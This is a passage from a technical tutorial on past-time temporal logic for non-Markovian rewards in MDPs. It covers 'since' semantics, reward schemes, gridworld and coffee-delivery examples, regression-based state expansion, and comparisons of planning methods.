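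A programmer can run into this limit by accident. One version of Copilot's library defines "since" using its "once" and "always been" operators. In that code, a since b means that at every step so far, if b had held at some earlier step, then a held, so a must have held at every step since the *first* b. Consider a robot that steps on brown, then blue, then brown again, and then charges. The robot is dry and the standard ¬blue S brown is true, but the version in the code is false because the robot touched blue after its first visit to brown. That version also stays false for the rest of the run, because its outermost operator is "always been", whose bit can't switch back on. The documentation for version 4.0 of Copilot's library describes "since" in the standard way, saying that b holds at some time and a holds continuously after that.

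Published results on the fragment with only "once" agree with the counting argument and are more general. Adding H to this fragment changes nothing, since H abbreviates ¬O¬. Li and Cotterell prove that a formula in the fragment can define a set of sequences if and only if the smallest finite-state machine for that set is "partially ordered", meaning it never returns to a state it has left. The machine for the drying rule goes from dry to wet and back to dry, so no formula in the fragment can define that rule. Their own example is the set of strings ab, abab, ababab and so on, whose machine alternates between two states in the same way.

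Another of Li and Cotterell's examples depends on when a formula is evaluated. In their version of the fragment, no formula can define the strings that end in b, because the last symbol is already in the past when the formula is evaluated. Here the proposition b defines those strings by itself, because a formula is evaluated at the last step of the history. The two conventions agree on the drying rule if we consider only runs that end on a yellow tile. The earlier tiles are then strictly in the past, and the formula has to determine from them whether the robot is dry, so Li and Cotterell's theorem applies to the rule.

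Li and Cotterell were interested in this fragment because of transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. They prove that an idealised transformer with fixed numerical precision can recognise exactly the sets of strings that formulas with only "once" can define. They also trained small transformers without position information on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. On each of the five languages inside the fragment, at least one training run reached 100% accuracy. On the seven outside it, the best runs reached between 52% and 90%. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a stored state at every symbol, reached 100% on all twelve in at least one run, so the languages outside the fragment were probably not too hard to learn from the training data. The experiment tested only one small transformer architecture on artificial languages,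 so it provides little evidence about large models that do have position information.

Adding "since" is enough to reach the expressive power of full temporal logic. Borelli and colleagues cite the theorem that cascades of reset automata recognise exactly the star-free languages, those that a regular expression can describe with union, concatenation and complement but without unlimited repetition. According to Li and Cotterell, full temporal logic can define the same languages.

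### If the second event never happened

A sentence such as "she hasn't smoked since the operation" takes for granted that there was an operation. The formula a S b explicitly requires b to have held at some step, so it is false if b never held, even if a has held at every step. Logicians call this the strong reading of "since".

The drying rule contains O blue because of the strong reading of S. Without it, the rule would be H(yellow → (¬blue S brown)). A robot that walks over plain tiles to the charger has never touched brown, so ¬blue S brown is false and the run violates the shorter rule. That rule would force every robot to visit a drying tile, including those that never got wet. The guard O blue limits the requirement to robots that have been in the water.

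The weak reading of "since" is also true if b never held, provided that a has held from the beginning. It can be defined as H a ∨ (a S b). With it, the guard can go:

H(yellow → (H ¬blue ∨ (¬blue S brown))).

This formula is equivalent to the original because H ¬blue means the same as ¬O blue, and "if the robot has been on blue, it must be dry" is the same condition as "either the robot has never been on blue, or it is dry".

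A monitor can store the weak "since" in one bit. The update is the same as for the strong version, m′ = b or (a and m), but the bit starts at 1 instead of 0. It stays on as long as a holds, and switches off if a fails before b has happened. The original formula needs three bits, one for each of its temporal operators, O, S and H. The version with the weak "since" needs only two, one for whether the robot is dry and one for whether it has always obeyed the rule so far. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count the same two bits, with on and off exchanged.

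The guard also becomes unnecessary if one describes the wet robot instead of the dry one. The robot is wet if it has been on blue and has not touched brown since, which is ¬brown S blue. If it has never been on blue, the strong "since" is false, and this time that is the right answer. The rule becomes

H(yellow → ¬(¬brown S blue)).

It agrees with the original as long as no tile is both blue and brown. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti list a formula of nearly the same form, ¬(¬b S (a ∧ ¬b)), as the past-time version of two standard patterns, "sometime-after" in the planning language PDDL3 and "response" in DECLARE, a language for describing business processes. Both require every a to be accompanied or followed by a b. The extra ¬b covers steps at which a and b happen together, so with a as blue and b as brown, the formula would also handle a tile of both colours correctly. In these terms,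 the drying rule requires that whenever the robot charges, drying has followed every visit to the water.

### Bus tickets and decontamination

Two formulas in the 2020 survey by De Giacomo and colleagues use "since" in slightly different ways. The first expresses the rule that every time you took the bus, you had bought a new ticket beforehand:

H(takeB → Y(¬takeB S buyT)).

The inner part, ¬takeB S buyT, is true if you have bought a ticket and have not taken a bus since, so you hold an unused ticket. The Y applies this condition to the step before boarding. Without the Y, ¬takeB would fail when you board, because takeB is true then, and you could satisfy the rule only by buying the ticket at that same step.

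With the Y in place, "buy, ride, buy, ride" satisfies the formula. "Buy, ride, ride" violates it, because the first ride uses up the ticket. A rule with "once" instead of "since", H(takeB → O buyT), would let a passenger ride any number of times on one ticket. "Since" doesn't count tickets, so "buy, buy, ride, ride" also violates the formula, although the passenger paid for both rides. The first purchase turns the bit on, the second leaves it on, and the first ride turns it off.

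Someone who boards at step 0 breaks the rule, because Y is false when there is no earlier step. The proposition takeB must be true only at the step when someone boards. If it were true throughout the journey, a ride of three steps would need three tickets.

The second formula describes a robot that has finished its job and has stayed in clean areas since it was decontaminated:

TaskDone ∧ (InCleanArea S Decontaminated).

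The strong reading of "since" is right here, because under it a robot that has never been decontaminated does not satisfy the formula, even if it has only ever been in clean areas. The robot may have been anywhere before its decontamination, and may even have been decontaminated in a dirty area, because InCleanArea only has to hold afterwards.

The formula has no H at the front, so it has to hold only at the present step, not at every step so far. A robot that walks into a dirty area makes it false, and can make it true again by going through decontamination and returning to a clean area, as long as TaskDone still holds. The drying rule's outermost operator is H, so a robot that has charged while wet can't make that formula true again by drying off.

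## From a true-or-false formula to a reward

A formula's truth value can change at every step of a run. The decontamination formula, for example, can switch between true and false many times. To turn a formula into a reward, a designer therefore has to decide at which steps its truth value counts.

### One reward at the end or a reward at every step

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues judge only complete runs, all of the same length τ, while Bacchus and colleagues check their formulas at every step. To set up rewards at every step, the designer writes a finite list of formulas φ₁, φ₂, … and gives each one a number rᵢ, which is negative for a penalty. At each step, the agent receives the numbers of all the formulas that its history so far satisfies:

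R(s₀, …, sₙ) = Σ rᵢ, summed over every i for which s₀, …, sₙ satisfies φᵢ.

If none of the formulas contains a temporal operator, every reward depends only on the current state and the problem is an ordinary MDP. Later researchers kept this scheme in other logics. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), which uses formulas about the future, also rewards the agent whenever the run so far satisfies a formula. *DeepDFA* (2026) still defines the reward as a function of the states and actions up to the present.

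The two schemes can favour different behaviour for the same formula. The complete gridworld task joins O yellow, H ¬red and the drying rule with "and". Suppose lava damages the robot but doesn't end the run, which lasts from step 0 to step 5. One robot takes a short cut, charges at step 2 and touches lava at step 4. Another goes the long way round and charges at step 5. Neither gets wet.

| Run | Formula true at steps | Reward at the end | Return with a reward at every step (γ = 0.9) |
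|---|---|---|---|
| charges at step 2, touches lava at step 4 | 2, 3 | 0 | 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539 |
| charges at step 5, never touches lava | 5 | 1 | 0.590 |

With a reward at every step, the robot that touched lava keeps what it earned beforehand and comes out ahead. More generally, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) explain in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* that an agent rewarded only for complete runs gets no credit for formulas it made true earlier, so it has to make as many as possible true at the same time.

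They also show how to use methods built for rewards at every step to reward complete runs. They add an action called "stop" and a proposition called "done". Stopping makes "done" true and changes nothing else, and the agent can't act afterwards. They then replace each reward formula φ with done ∧ φ, which can be true only once the run is over.

Past-time formulas need a small change to this recipe. Stopping doesn't change the other labels, so the final step repeats the labels of the step before it, and a formula containing Y may have a different truth value there. For example, g ∧ ¬Y O g means that g is true for the first time. This formula can never be true at the final step, because if g holds there, it also held one step earlier. Writing done ∧ Y φ avoids this by checking φ at the last step before "done".

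If all runs have the same length, no stop action is needed. *Representing Rewards with PLTL* (Thiébaux, 2006) lists a formula that rewards the nth state whatever its properties. In the notation used here, τ copies of Y followed by ¬Y true is a formula that is true only at step τ. Joining it to φ with "and" gives a single reward at the end. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) gets the same result by treating each complete history as a state and giving a reward of 0 to every history shorter than τ.

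If the length is fixed, discounting multiplies every reward by the same factor γ^τ, so it doesn't change which policy is best. If the agent chooses when to stop, discounting gives it a reason to stop as soon as the formula is true. In both cases the agent gets no feedback before the end, and Brafman and colleagues remark that the reward then comes as a "surprise".

### Three ways to reward one goal

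With a reward at every step, even "reach the goal" has several meanings. Suppose a run goes from step 0 to step 5 and a proposition g is true at steps 2 and 4. The reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Formula | True at steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| g | 2, 4 | 0.9² + 0.9⁴ = 1.466 |
| O g | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ = 2.786 |
| g ∧ ¬Y O g | 2 | 0.9² = 0.81 |

Bacchus and colleagues note that rewarding g gives the agent a reason to keep g true, which here means staying at the goal, provided the reward is larger than what it could earn by doing something else. If this agent had stayed at the goal from step 2 onwards, it would have earned 2.786 instead of 1.466.

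Under O g, the agent earns a reward at every step from its first success onwards, wherever it goes next. It has a reason to arrive early but none to stay or come back. The formula g ∧ ¬Y O g rewards only the first success, and with discounting it also encourages the agent to arrive early.

In a run that never ends, if the first success comes at step T, the return is γᵀ/(1 − γ) under O g and γᵀ under g ∧ ¬Y O g. These differ by a constant factor, which is 10 when γ is 0.9, so the two formulas rank all policies the same way if there are no other rewards. If there are other rewards, the factor can change which policy is best. An agent that earns 1 for its first success might delay it to collect a reward of 3 elsewhere, but it would be less likely to delay if success were worth ten times as much. Without discounting, O g still favours early success in a run of fixed length, whereas g ∧ ¬Y O g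 gives a total of 1 whenever the first success comes.

Bacchus and colleagues also describe two compromises between rewarding every visit and rewarding only one. Write Y≤k a for "a was true at one or more of the k steps before this one", which abbreviates Y a ∨ YY a ∨ … with up to k copies of Y. The formula

g ∧ ¬Y≤k g

gives a reward for reaching g only if g was false at all of the previous k steps. An agent that stays at the goal earns one reward and then nothing. To earn another, it has to leave for at least k steps and return. The formula g ∧ Y≤k ¬g instead gives a reward for up to k steps in a row after each arrival.

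Thiébaux writes the periodic reward slightly differently, requiring ¬g at each of the k previous steps. If Y is false whenever there is no earlier step, as in the definition above, this version gives no reward for a goal reached before step k, while g ∧ ¬Y≤k g does, because some of the steps Thiébaux's version requires don't exist.

### Rewards for answering a request

Bacchus and colleagues regard a goal that is always desirable as a leftover from classical planning. They expect an agent in a continuing process to respond to commands that arise from time to time, which it may fulfil, forget or answer too late. Their formulas for this relate a command c to a goal g.

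Suppose c is a request for coffee and g is a delivery. In the run below, the robot delivers coffee at step 0, before anybody has asked for it. Someone requests coffee at step 1, and the robot delivers at steps 3, 4 and 7.

| Formula | Reading | Reward at steps |
|---|---|---|
| g ∧ O c | coffee now, and a request now or earlier | 3, 4, 7 |
| g ∧ Y(¬g S c) | the first coffee after a request | 3 |
| g ∧ Y c | coffee exactly one step after a request | none |
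| g ∧ Y≤3 c | coffee within three steps of a request | 3, 4 |
| g ∧ Y≤3 c ∧ Y(¬g S c) | the first coffee after a request, within three steps of one | 3 |

The formula g ∧ O c gives no reward for the unrequested coffee at step 0. But the bit for O c stays on after the first request, so the robot can keep earning rewards by delivering coffee for the rest of the run.

The formula for the first answer fixes this with "since". The bit for ¬g S c switches on at the request and off at the delivery, like the bit for an unused bus ticket, which switches on at the purchase and off at the ride. Two requests followed by one delivery therefore earn one reward, and a second delivery earns nothing. The formula needs Y for the same reason the ticket rule does.

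To reward speed, Bacchus and colleagues use several formulas at once:

- g ∧ Y c, with reward r₁
- g ∧ Y≤2 c, with reward r₂
- g ∧ Y≤3 c, with reward r₃

If coffee comes one step after the request, all three formulas are true and the reward is r₁ + r₂ + r₃. The reward is r₂ + r₃ after two steps, r₃ after three, and zero after that. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are all 1, the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. The list as a whole therefore gives a graded reward, even though each formula is only true or false.

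These formulas reward repeated deliveries. A robot that delivers coffee at each of the three steps after a request earns 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 before discounting, twice as much as one that delivers a single cup immediately. Joining Y(¬g S c) to each formula with "and" restricts the reward to the first cup.

Discounting alone also favours speed, but it gives the designer less control. It sets no deadline, and the designer can't change how much one step of delay lowers a reward's value without also changing how the agent values every other future reward.

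### Requiring both tasks or adding their rewards

The reward for meeting specifications A and B at once is the smaller of their rewards. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues likewise define the reward for "A or B" as the larger of the two. The reward for "not A" is 1 minus A's reward, and the reward for "if A then B" is the larger of B's reward and 1 minus A's reward.

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that tasks obey the usual laws of "and", "or" and "not" if their final rewards can take only two values. A third value can break these laws. If a run scored 0.5 on task A, it would also score 0.5 on "not A", and so 0.5 on "A or not A", where every run should score 1.

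Applying the minimum to whole runs can give a different result from applying it at each step. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes the minimum of two rewards separately for each state and action. Suppose one reward is 1 on yellow tiles, the other is 1 on brown tiles, and no tile has both colours. The minimum on each tile is then 0, so a robot that visits both kinds of tile gets no reward. This matches the formula yellow ∧ brown, which requires both colours at once. The formula for visiting both colours, possibly at different times, is O yellow ∧ O brown.

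The minimum also has to come before averaging over runs. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between tasks A and B completes each with probability 0.5, so the smaller of the two averages is 0.5. But it never does both in the same run, so its expected reward for "A and B" is 0.

A common alternative is to add the two rewards, which can change which policy is chosen. Suppose policy 1 always does task A and never does task B, while policy 2 does both tasks with probability 0.45 and otherwise does neither.

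| | Expected reward for A | Expected reward for B | Sum | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Policy 1 has the higher sum, although it never completes the joint task. If these are the only two policies, policy 2 has the higher weighted sum when the weight of B is more than about 1.22 times the weight of A. But if there is also a policy 3, which always does B and never A, no positive weights put policy 2 first. With positive weights w for A and v for B, policy 2 scores 0.45(w + v). The larger weight is at least 0.5(w + v), and one of the single-task policies scores that weight in full.

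Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues similarly object to combining the gridworld's subtasks by a weighted sum because, depending on the reward scales and the discount factor, "wildly different behaviors would result". They also give an example in which a learned Markovian reward leads the robot into lava after a small change to the map.

Bacchus and colleagues add the rewards of different formulas, which they say is not a restriction. A designer can still require both tasks by rewarding the single formula "A and B" and giving no reward to A or B separately. To give 1 for either task alone and 5 for both, the designer can attach 1 to A, 1 to B and 3 to "A and B". The same method works for any assignment of numbers to the possible combinations, though the number of combinations doubles with each new formula.

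If the reward requires both A and B, but no policy can do both in the same run, every policy has an expected reward of 0 and the agent has no reason to do even one of them. Adding separate rewards for A and B would at least give it a reason to do one.

### Expected reward as a probability of success

If the agent receives 1 for success and 0 for failure at the end of a run, and succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is

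1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p.

An agent that maximises this reward therefore maximises its probability p of satisfying the formula. Rewards other than 1 and 0 can also work. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that with a reward of a for success and b for failure, the expected reward is ap + b(1 − p), from which one can recover p. They exclude only the case where a and b are both zero, but p cannot be recovered whenever a and b are equal, because the expected reward is then the same for every p. a must also be larger than b so that maximising the reward maximises p. Rewards of 100 for success and 0 for failure therefore produce the same best policies as 1 and 0, provided the agent cannot earn other rewards too.

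*Topological Approximate Dynamic Programming under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2019) notes that discounting turns this expected reward into a "discounted probability" of satisfying the formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's treatment of runs with variable length gives this a concrete meaning. They let each run end with a fixed probability at every step. If that probability is 0.1, a run lasts until step 2 with probability 0.81, which is also the discounted reward for a first success at step 2 when γ is 0.9. The discounted probability is then the ordinary probability that the agent succeeds before the run breaks off. (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia write γ for the probability of ending, so the discount factor in the usual sense is 1 minus their γ.)

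If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step where the formula is true, the expected return is the sum over all steps t of γᵗ times the probability that the formula is true at step t. For O g, this is the expected number of steps at which the agent has already reached the goal, with later steps counting for less. The expected return is usually not a probability, but the formula for a first success is an exception because it is true at most once in a run. Without discounting, its expected return is the probability that the agent ever reaches the goal.

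A drawback of ranking policies by their probability of success is that all failures count the same. Let task A be "never touch lava" and task B be "reach the charger". Under policy 1, the robot now stays safely where it is and never charges. Under policy 2, it tries a narrow path past the lava. It reaches the charger safely 45% of the time, and otherwise slips into the lava before charging. Policy 2 is better for "A and B", because staying safe without charging counts as just as much of a failure as falling into the lava. If the robot is expensive, its owner would probably prefer policy 1.

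The owner could add a penalty of w for touching lava. Policy 2's expected reward would then be 0.45 − 0.55w, which is below policy 1's reward of 0 if w is greater than about 0.82. The penalty takes the severity of a failure into account, but the owner again has to decide how much one requirement is worth compared with another, which the binary reward was supposed to avoid.

A single formula also gives every success the same reward. A robot that charges after three moves and one that wanders for nine moves first both earn 1 if they meet the deadline. Some logics can distinguish such cases by replacing true and false with degrees of satisfaction. In ordinary past-time LTL, a designer can use a list of formulas, like the one that rewards faster coffee, but has to choose a reward for each formula.

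For "run as fast as possible", Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reply that the risk of losing at each step gives a runner a reason to hurry. Suppose that risk is 5%. The probability of winning is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for a runner who needs 10 steps, and 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, for one who needs 20.

The reply depends on how the risk arises. If there is no risk, the runner is sure to win and has no reason to hurry. If running faster is risky, the fastest run may not be the best one. A sprinter who finishes in 10 steps with a 10% risk at each step wins about 35% of the time, slightly less often than a runner who takes 20 steps with a 5% risk at each.

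## Turning a past-time formula into a problem standard methods can solve

Value iteration and policy iteration need a finite list of states with a reward for each. A past-time formula doesn't provide one directly, but its truth depends only on the current state and one stored bit per temporal operator. Treating each combination of a state and its stored bits as a separate state makes the reward Markovian again. In 1996 Bacchus and colleagues showed how to build these larger states automatically and leave out bits that can't affect any reward.

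### Moving a formula one step back

Their method relies on an operation called regression. Take a formula φ and the current state s. The regression of φ through s is a formula about the history up to the previous step, and it was true then if and only if φ is true now. Writing φ⁻ for the regression of φ through s, the rules are:

| Formula | Its regression through s |
|---|---|
| a proposition p | true if p is a label of s, otherwise false |
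| ¬φ | ¬φ⁻ |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ⁻ ∧ ψ⁻ |
| Y φ | φ |
| φ S ψ | ψ⁻ ∨ (φ⁻ ∧ (φ S ψ)) |
| O φ | φ⁻ ∨ O φ |
| H φ | φ⁻ ∧ H φ |

The current state determines whether each proposition is true, so each one becomes "true" or "false". Y disappears, because the formula inside it already refers to the previous step. A formula built with any of the other three operators splits into a part about the present and an unchanged copy of itself that refers to the previous step. The rules require a previous step, so at the first step of a run one evaluates the formula directly.

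Take the drying rule, and call it D:

D = H((yellow ∧ O blue) → (¬blue S brown)).

Suppose the robot has just stepped onto a yellow tile. Working from the inside out:

- yellow becomes true.
- O blue becomes false ∨ O blue, which is just O blue.
- ¬blue S brown becomes false ∨ (true ∧ (¬blue S brown)), which is ¬blue S brown again.
- The part inside H therefore becomes O blue → (¬blue S brown). Call this formula Dry.
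- H adds a copy of the whole rule, so the result is Dry ∧ D.

The robot obeys the rule on arriving at the charger if it had obeyed the rule up to the previous step and was dry at that step. On a tile of any other colour, yellow becomes false, so the implication is true and D regresses to itself.

Regression has produced a new formula, Dry, whose value the planner needs before the robot charges. Regressing Dry through a blue tile makes it false, regressing it through a brown tile makes it true, and any other tile leaves it unchanged, so Dry is the wet-or-dry bit that a designer would have added by hand.

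### The expansion algorithm

Bacchus and colleagues use regression in an algorithm with three phases:

1. For each state, choose a set of formulas to remember. Their truth values must settle every reward formula, and also the regression of every formula chosen for a state that could come next.
2. For each possible starting state, work out which of its chosen formulas are true and attach the answer to the state as a label. Then follow every possible transition. A formula is true after the move if its regression was true before it, and the old label settles that. Record each new pair of state and label, and stop when no transition leads to a new pair.
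3. Merge the labelled states that have the same rewards now and after every possible continuation, using a variant of the standard method for minimising finite-state machines.

The simplest choice in the first phase is to remember all the subformulas of the reward formulas. In the gridworld, the full task is

Task = H ¬red ∧ O yellow ∧ D,

which contains five temporal operators and therefore needs five bits. These have 32 combinations, of which 20 can occur on a plain tile if the map has every colour and the run continues after a failure. Twelve of the 20 are different ways of having failed, such as touching lava before or after getting wet. The third phase merges those twelve.

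The other choice is to start with the reward formula alone and add only what regression produces. For the gridworld this stops after three formulas:

| Formula | plain | blue | brown | yellow | red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Task | Task | Task | SafeDry | false |
| SafeDry = H ¬red ∧ D ∧ Dry | SafeDry | false | Safe | SafeDry | false |
| Safe = H ¬red ∧ D | Safe | Safe | Safe | SafeDry | false |

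Each entry is the regression of the formula on the left through a tile of that colour. Task and SafeDry can each be true only if Safe is true, so if Safe is false, all three are false and the robot has failed. If Safe is true, Task is true exactly when the robot has charged, and SafeDry is true exactly when it is dry. This gives four more combinations, for a total of five.

This choice can also take advantage of the map. If the map has no brown tiles, regression never produces Safe, and a robot that is wet and hasn't charged gets the same label as one that has failed. Sharing a label is correct here because neither robot can ever complete the task.

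But regression doesn't always stop so soon. According to Bacchus and colleagues, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the length of the reward formulas, and the sets of formulas can grow doubly exponentially. They suggest trying regression first and going back to subformulas for any reward formula that causes trouble.

### Five memory states for the gridworld

The five combinations form a monitor for the whole task. It starts in "dry, not charged" and then reads the colour of each tile, beginning with the starting tile.

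| Memory before the tile | plain | blue | brown | yellow | red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry, not charged | dry, not charged | wet, not charged | dry, not charged | dry, charged | failed |
| wet, not charged | wet, not charged | wet, not charged | dry, not charged | failed | failed |
| dry, charged | dry, charged | wet, charged | dry, charged | dry, charged | failed |
| wet, charged | wet, charged | wet, charged | dry, charged | failed | failed |
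| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The task formula is true in the two charged states and false in the other three. A robot that gets wet after charging still satisfies the formula, but it will fail if it returns to the charger without drying off.

No smaller monitor works on a map where all these continuations are possible. Charged and uncharged states differ immediately, because the formula is true in one case and false in the other. A step onto a yellow tile separates wet from dry, because the dry robot then satisfies the task and the wet one fails. The same step separates "dry, not charged" from "failed". Separating "wet, not charged" from "failed" takes two steps, brown and then yellow.

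The product process combines the monitor with the map. Each state is a pair (s, m) of a tile and a memory state, and the actions are the robot's usual moves. If a move leads from tile s to tile s′ with some probability, it leads from (s, m) to (s′, m′) with the same probability, where m′ is the table entry for m and the colour of s′. The reward depends only on the pair. When rewards are given at every step, the reward is 1 if m is one of the charged states and 0 otherwise.

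Many pairs can't occur. For instance, a robot on a blue tile is never dry, and a robot on a red tile has always failed. A 5 × 5 map with 18 plain tiles, three blue, two red, one brown and one yellow therefore has at most 106 labelled states instead of 125.

Suppose a junction has the charger immediately to the east and a drying tile immediately to the west. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in place, the discount factor is 0.9, and the run ends when the robot charges, with a reward of 1 if it is dry. For a dry robot, going east has a value V that satisfies

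V = 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × V),

which gives about 0.89. Each further successful move multiplies the value by about 0.89 again. A wet robot has to go west, come back and then go east, so its value at the junction is about 0.89³, or 0.71. If it went straight to the charger it would get nothing.

An ordinary stationary policy on the product process can choose east for (junction, dry) and west for (junction, wet). On the grid, this policy is history-dependent because the robot chooses different moves from the same tile.

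If the only reward comes at a fixed final step, the best move can also depend on how many steps remain. A solver can then work backwards from the last step, calculating a value for each pair at each step.

### Why the solution carries over

Bacchus and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the enlarged process is also optimal for the original problem. The proof uses two properties of the construction. First, once the starting state is fixed, each trajectory of the original process corresponds to exactly one trajectory of the enlarged process, and a policy gives both the same probability. This holds because the old label and the next state determine the next label. Second, both trajectories earn the same reward at every step.

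It follows that a policy on the enlarged process has the same expected return as the corresponding history-dependent policy on the original. Any policy that uses the complete history can also run on the enlarged process, but it can't beat the best stationary policy there, because the enlarged process is an ordinary MDP. The robot can therefore achieve the best expected return while remembering only its label.

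The robot can track the label without a sensor for it, because it computes the initial label from its starting tile and updates the label each time it observes a new tile. For the same reason, a reinforcement learner can use the construction without the transition probabilities. It runs the monitor alongside the environment and can treat each pair of tile and memory state as a single state for learning.

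### How much memory a formula can need

Five memory states are few, but a formula with n temporal subformulas can require up to 2ⁿ. Bacchus and colleagues give "P held n steps ago" as an example that needs all of them, because the monitor must store whether P held at each of the previous n steps. If two histories differ in the value of P at one of those steps, that step will eventually be exactly n steps in the past, and the formula will then be true for one history and false for the other. Each of the 2ⁿ patterns therefore needs its own memory state, which means more than a million states when n = 20.

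A similar formula can need far fewer memory states. For "coffee now, and a request at one of the previous three steps", the subformula method stores three bits, which have eight combinations. But only the most recent request matters, and it was one, two, three or more than three steps ago (never counts as more than three). Minimisation therefore leaves at most four memory states for each state of the original process. For a deadline of k steps, it leaves at most k + 1, compared with 2ᵏ combinations of bits.

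The 1996 paper also works through the reward formula Q ∧ YY P, "Q now and P two steps ago". With P and Q as the only propositions, there are four original states, and the example assumes that each can follow any other. If Q is true, the label must record whether P held two steps ago, which determines the present reward, and whether it held one step ago, which may determine the next one. Each of the two states with Q therefore needs four labels. If Q is false, there is no reward now whatever happened two steps ago, so the label only has to record whether P held one step ago, and each of these two states needs two labels. The total is 2 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 12, compared with 16 if every state had all four labels.

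### Reading a sequence backwards

This exponential bound is lower than the corresponding bound for future-time formulas, which is doubly exponential. De Giacomo and colleagues explain the difference in their 2020 survey using alternating automata, which are finite-state machines whose transitions are Boolean conditions. After reading a symbol in state q₁, for example, an alternating automaton might accept the rest of the sequence if q₂ accepts it, or if q₃ and q₄ both do. A formula of LTLf, the logic with "next" and "until" on finite trajectories, translates into an alternating automaton with roughly one state per subformula.

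Planning under uncertainty requires a deterministic automaton, which is always in exactly one state. If the automaton reads the sequence from the beginning, it must track at each point what the remaining symbols have to satisfy, such as "q₂, or both q₃ and q₄". These conditions are Boolean combinations of the n original states, and the number of different combinations can grow doubly exponentially in n.

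Now suppose it reads the sequence from the end. For each of the n states, it can determine whether that state accepts the part read so far, using only the answers it had before reading the latest symbol. It stores just these n yes-or-no answers rather than open conditions, so it needs at most 2ⁿ states.

De Giacomo and colleagues turn a past-time formula into a future-time one of the same length by replacing every Y with "next" and every S with "until". The original formula is true of a history exactly when the new one is true of that history in reverse. For example, a S b means that, going back from the present, a holds until a step where b holds, which is what "a until b" means on the reversed history. The new formula has an alternating automaton of about the same size, which can be converted into a deterministic automaton that has at most exponentially many states and reads its input from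 the end. Since the input is the reversed history, this automaton reads the original history in its normal order.

The yes-or-no answers this machine stores are the truth values of the past-time subformulas, so it is essentially the same monitor as before. The direction matters because the past is already settled, whereas evaluating a formula about the future requires accounting for every way the run could continue.

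As a result, the worst-case time for solving an MDP is singly exponential in the length of the formulas for past-time rewards and doubly exponential for LTLf rewards. The advantage applies only to requirements that can be written compactly in past-time form, since translating between the two logics can add more computation than it saves. It also disappears if each action has only one possible outcome, because a planner then has to find only one successful sequence and can use a smaller, nondeterministic automaton.

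### Planning without listing the states

The 1996 algorithm lists every labelled state, which is impractical when propositions define the states, because 30 propositions allow about a billion states. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) therefore start from a compact model that uses a small decision tree to describe each action's effect on each proposition. They add the temporal bits as further variables with their own decision trees. The conversion is quick and doesn't require listing the states.

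The enlarged process is usually not minimal, but some solvers for compact models can ignore irrelevant variables, even those that are irrelevant only under good policies. For example, the 1997 paper considers a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. In bad weather, delivery may be so risky that the best policy never attempts it, and the solver can then ignore the time of the order. The 1996 method has to keep that information because it must account for every possible policy.

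Thiébaux and colleagues note that neither paper reports an implementation. They implemented both approaches and compared them with a method of their own. Their method uses a future-time logic with a special symbol for "the reward is due now". After every step, it rewrites the formula into a condition on what is still to come. It creates labelled states only when the solver reaches them.

Their artificial test problems used four hand-written sets of action rules and a collection of random ones. The type of reward affected the methods' performance more than the action rules did. The table gives their results on the hand-written rules for up to 12 propositions. "Regression" is the 1996 method with regressed formulas, "temporal variables" is the 1997 method and "rewriting" is their own method.

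| Rewarded behaviour | Growth of the smallest equivalent MDP | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| all n propositions true for the first time | by a constant factor | temporal variables, after a check of which states are reachable | regression |
| n propositions true one after another from the start | in proportion to n | rewriting | temporal variables |
| one proposition, then the next on the list one step later | polynomial in n | temporal variables | rewriting |
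| all n propositions true n steps ago | in proportion to 2ⁿ | temporal variables | regression |

The size of the smallest MDP doesn't reliably predict which method performs best. In the first row, regression was the slowest method, even though it lists states and the smallest MDP grows only by a constant factor. In the last row, temporal variables were the fastest up to 12 propositions but ran out of memory on larger problems, where the other methods did not.

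How a formula was written also affected solving time. One can write "all n propositions were true n steps ago" with a single chain of n Ys in front of the whole conjunction, or with a separate chain in front of each proposition. The two versions mean the same thing, but the second has n times as many temporal subformulas and took longer.

Thiébaux and colleagues also found that the regression method doesn't always give the smallest process when there are several reward formulas, although the 1996 paper says that it does. If two formulas carry the same reward and exactly one of them is true, planning doesn't require knowing which one, but the labels record it anyway. In an elevator problem with a reward for the first time each passenger reaches their floor, the labels recorded who had just arrived, which made the process as large as with the plain subformula method. Temporal variables were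 the fastest for small numbers of passengers but soon ran out of memory, and rewriting eventually became the fastest. Each point in that comparison comes from a single random problem, so the exact crossover point means little.

A future-time method did well here despite its worse theoretical bound. The bound applies to the worst formula of a given length, and most of these rewards were simple. Rewriting suits long sequences of events particularly well because it handles one event at a time, whereas the subformulas of a past-time formula no longer show the order of the events, so the planner has to reconstruct it.

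### Translation into ordinary planning problems

Planners that seek to reach a goal rather than maximize numerical rewards can use the same stored bits. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti translate a planning problem with a past-time goal into one with an ordinary goal about the final state. They write O and H in terms of S, then add one true-or-false fact for each Y and each S in the formula. These facts all start false. Every action keeps its usual effects and also applies the same update rules to the new facts. The new goal is for the formula to be true when evaluated from the current state and the stored facts.

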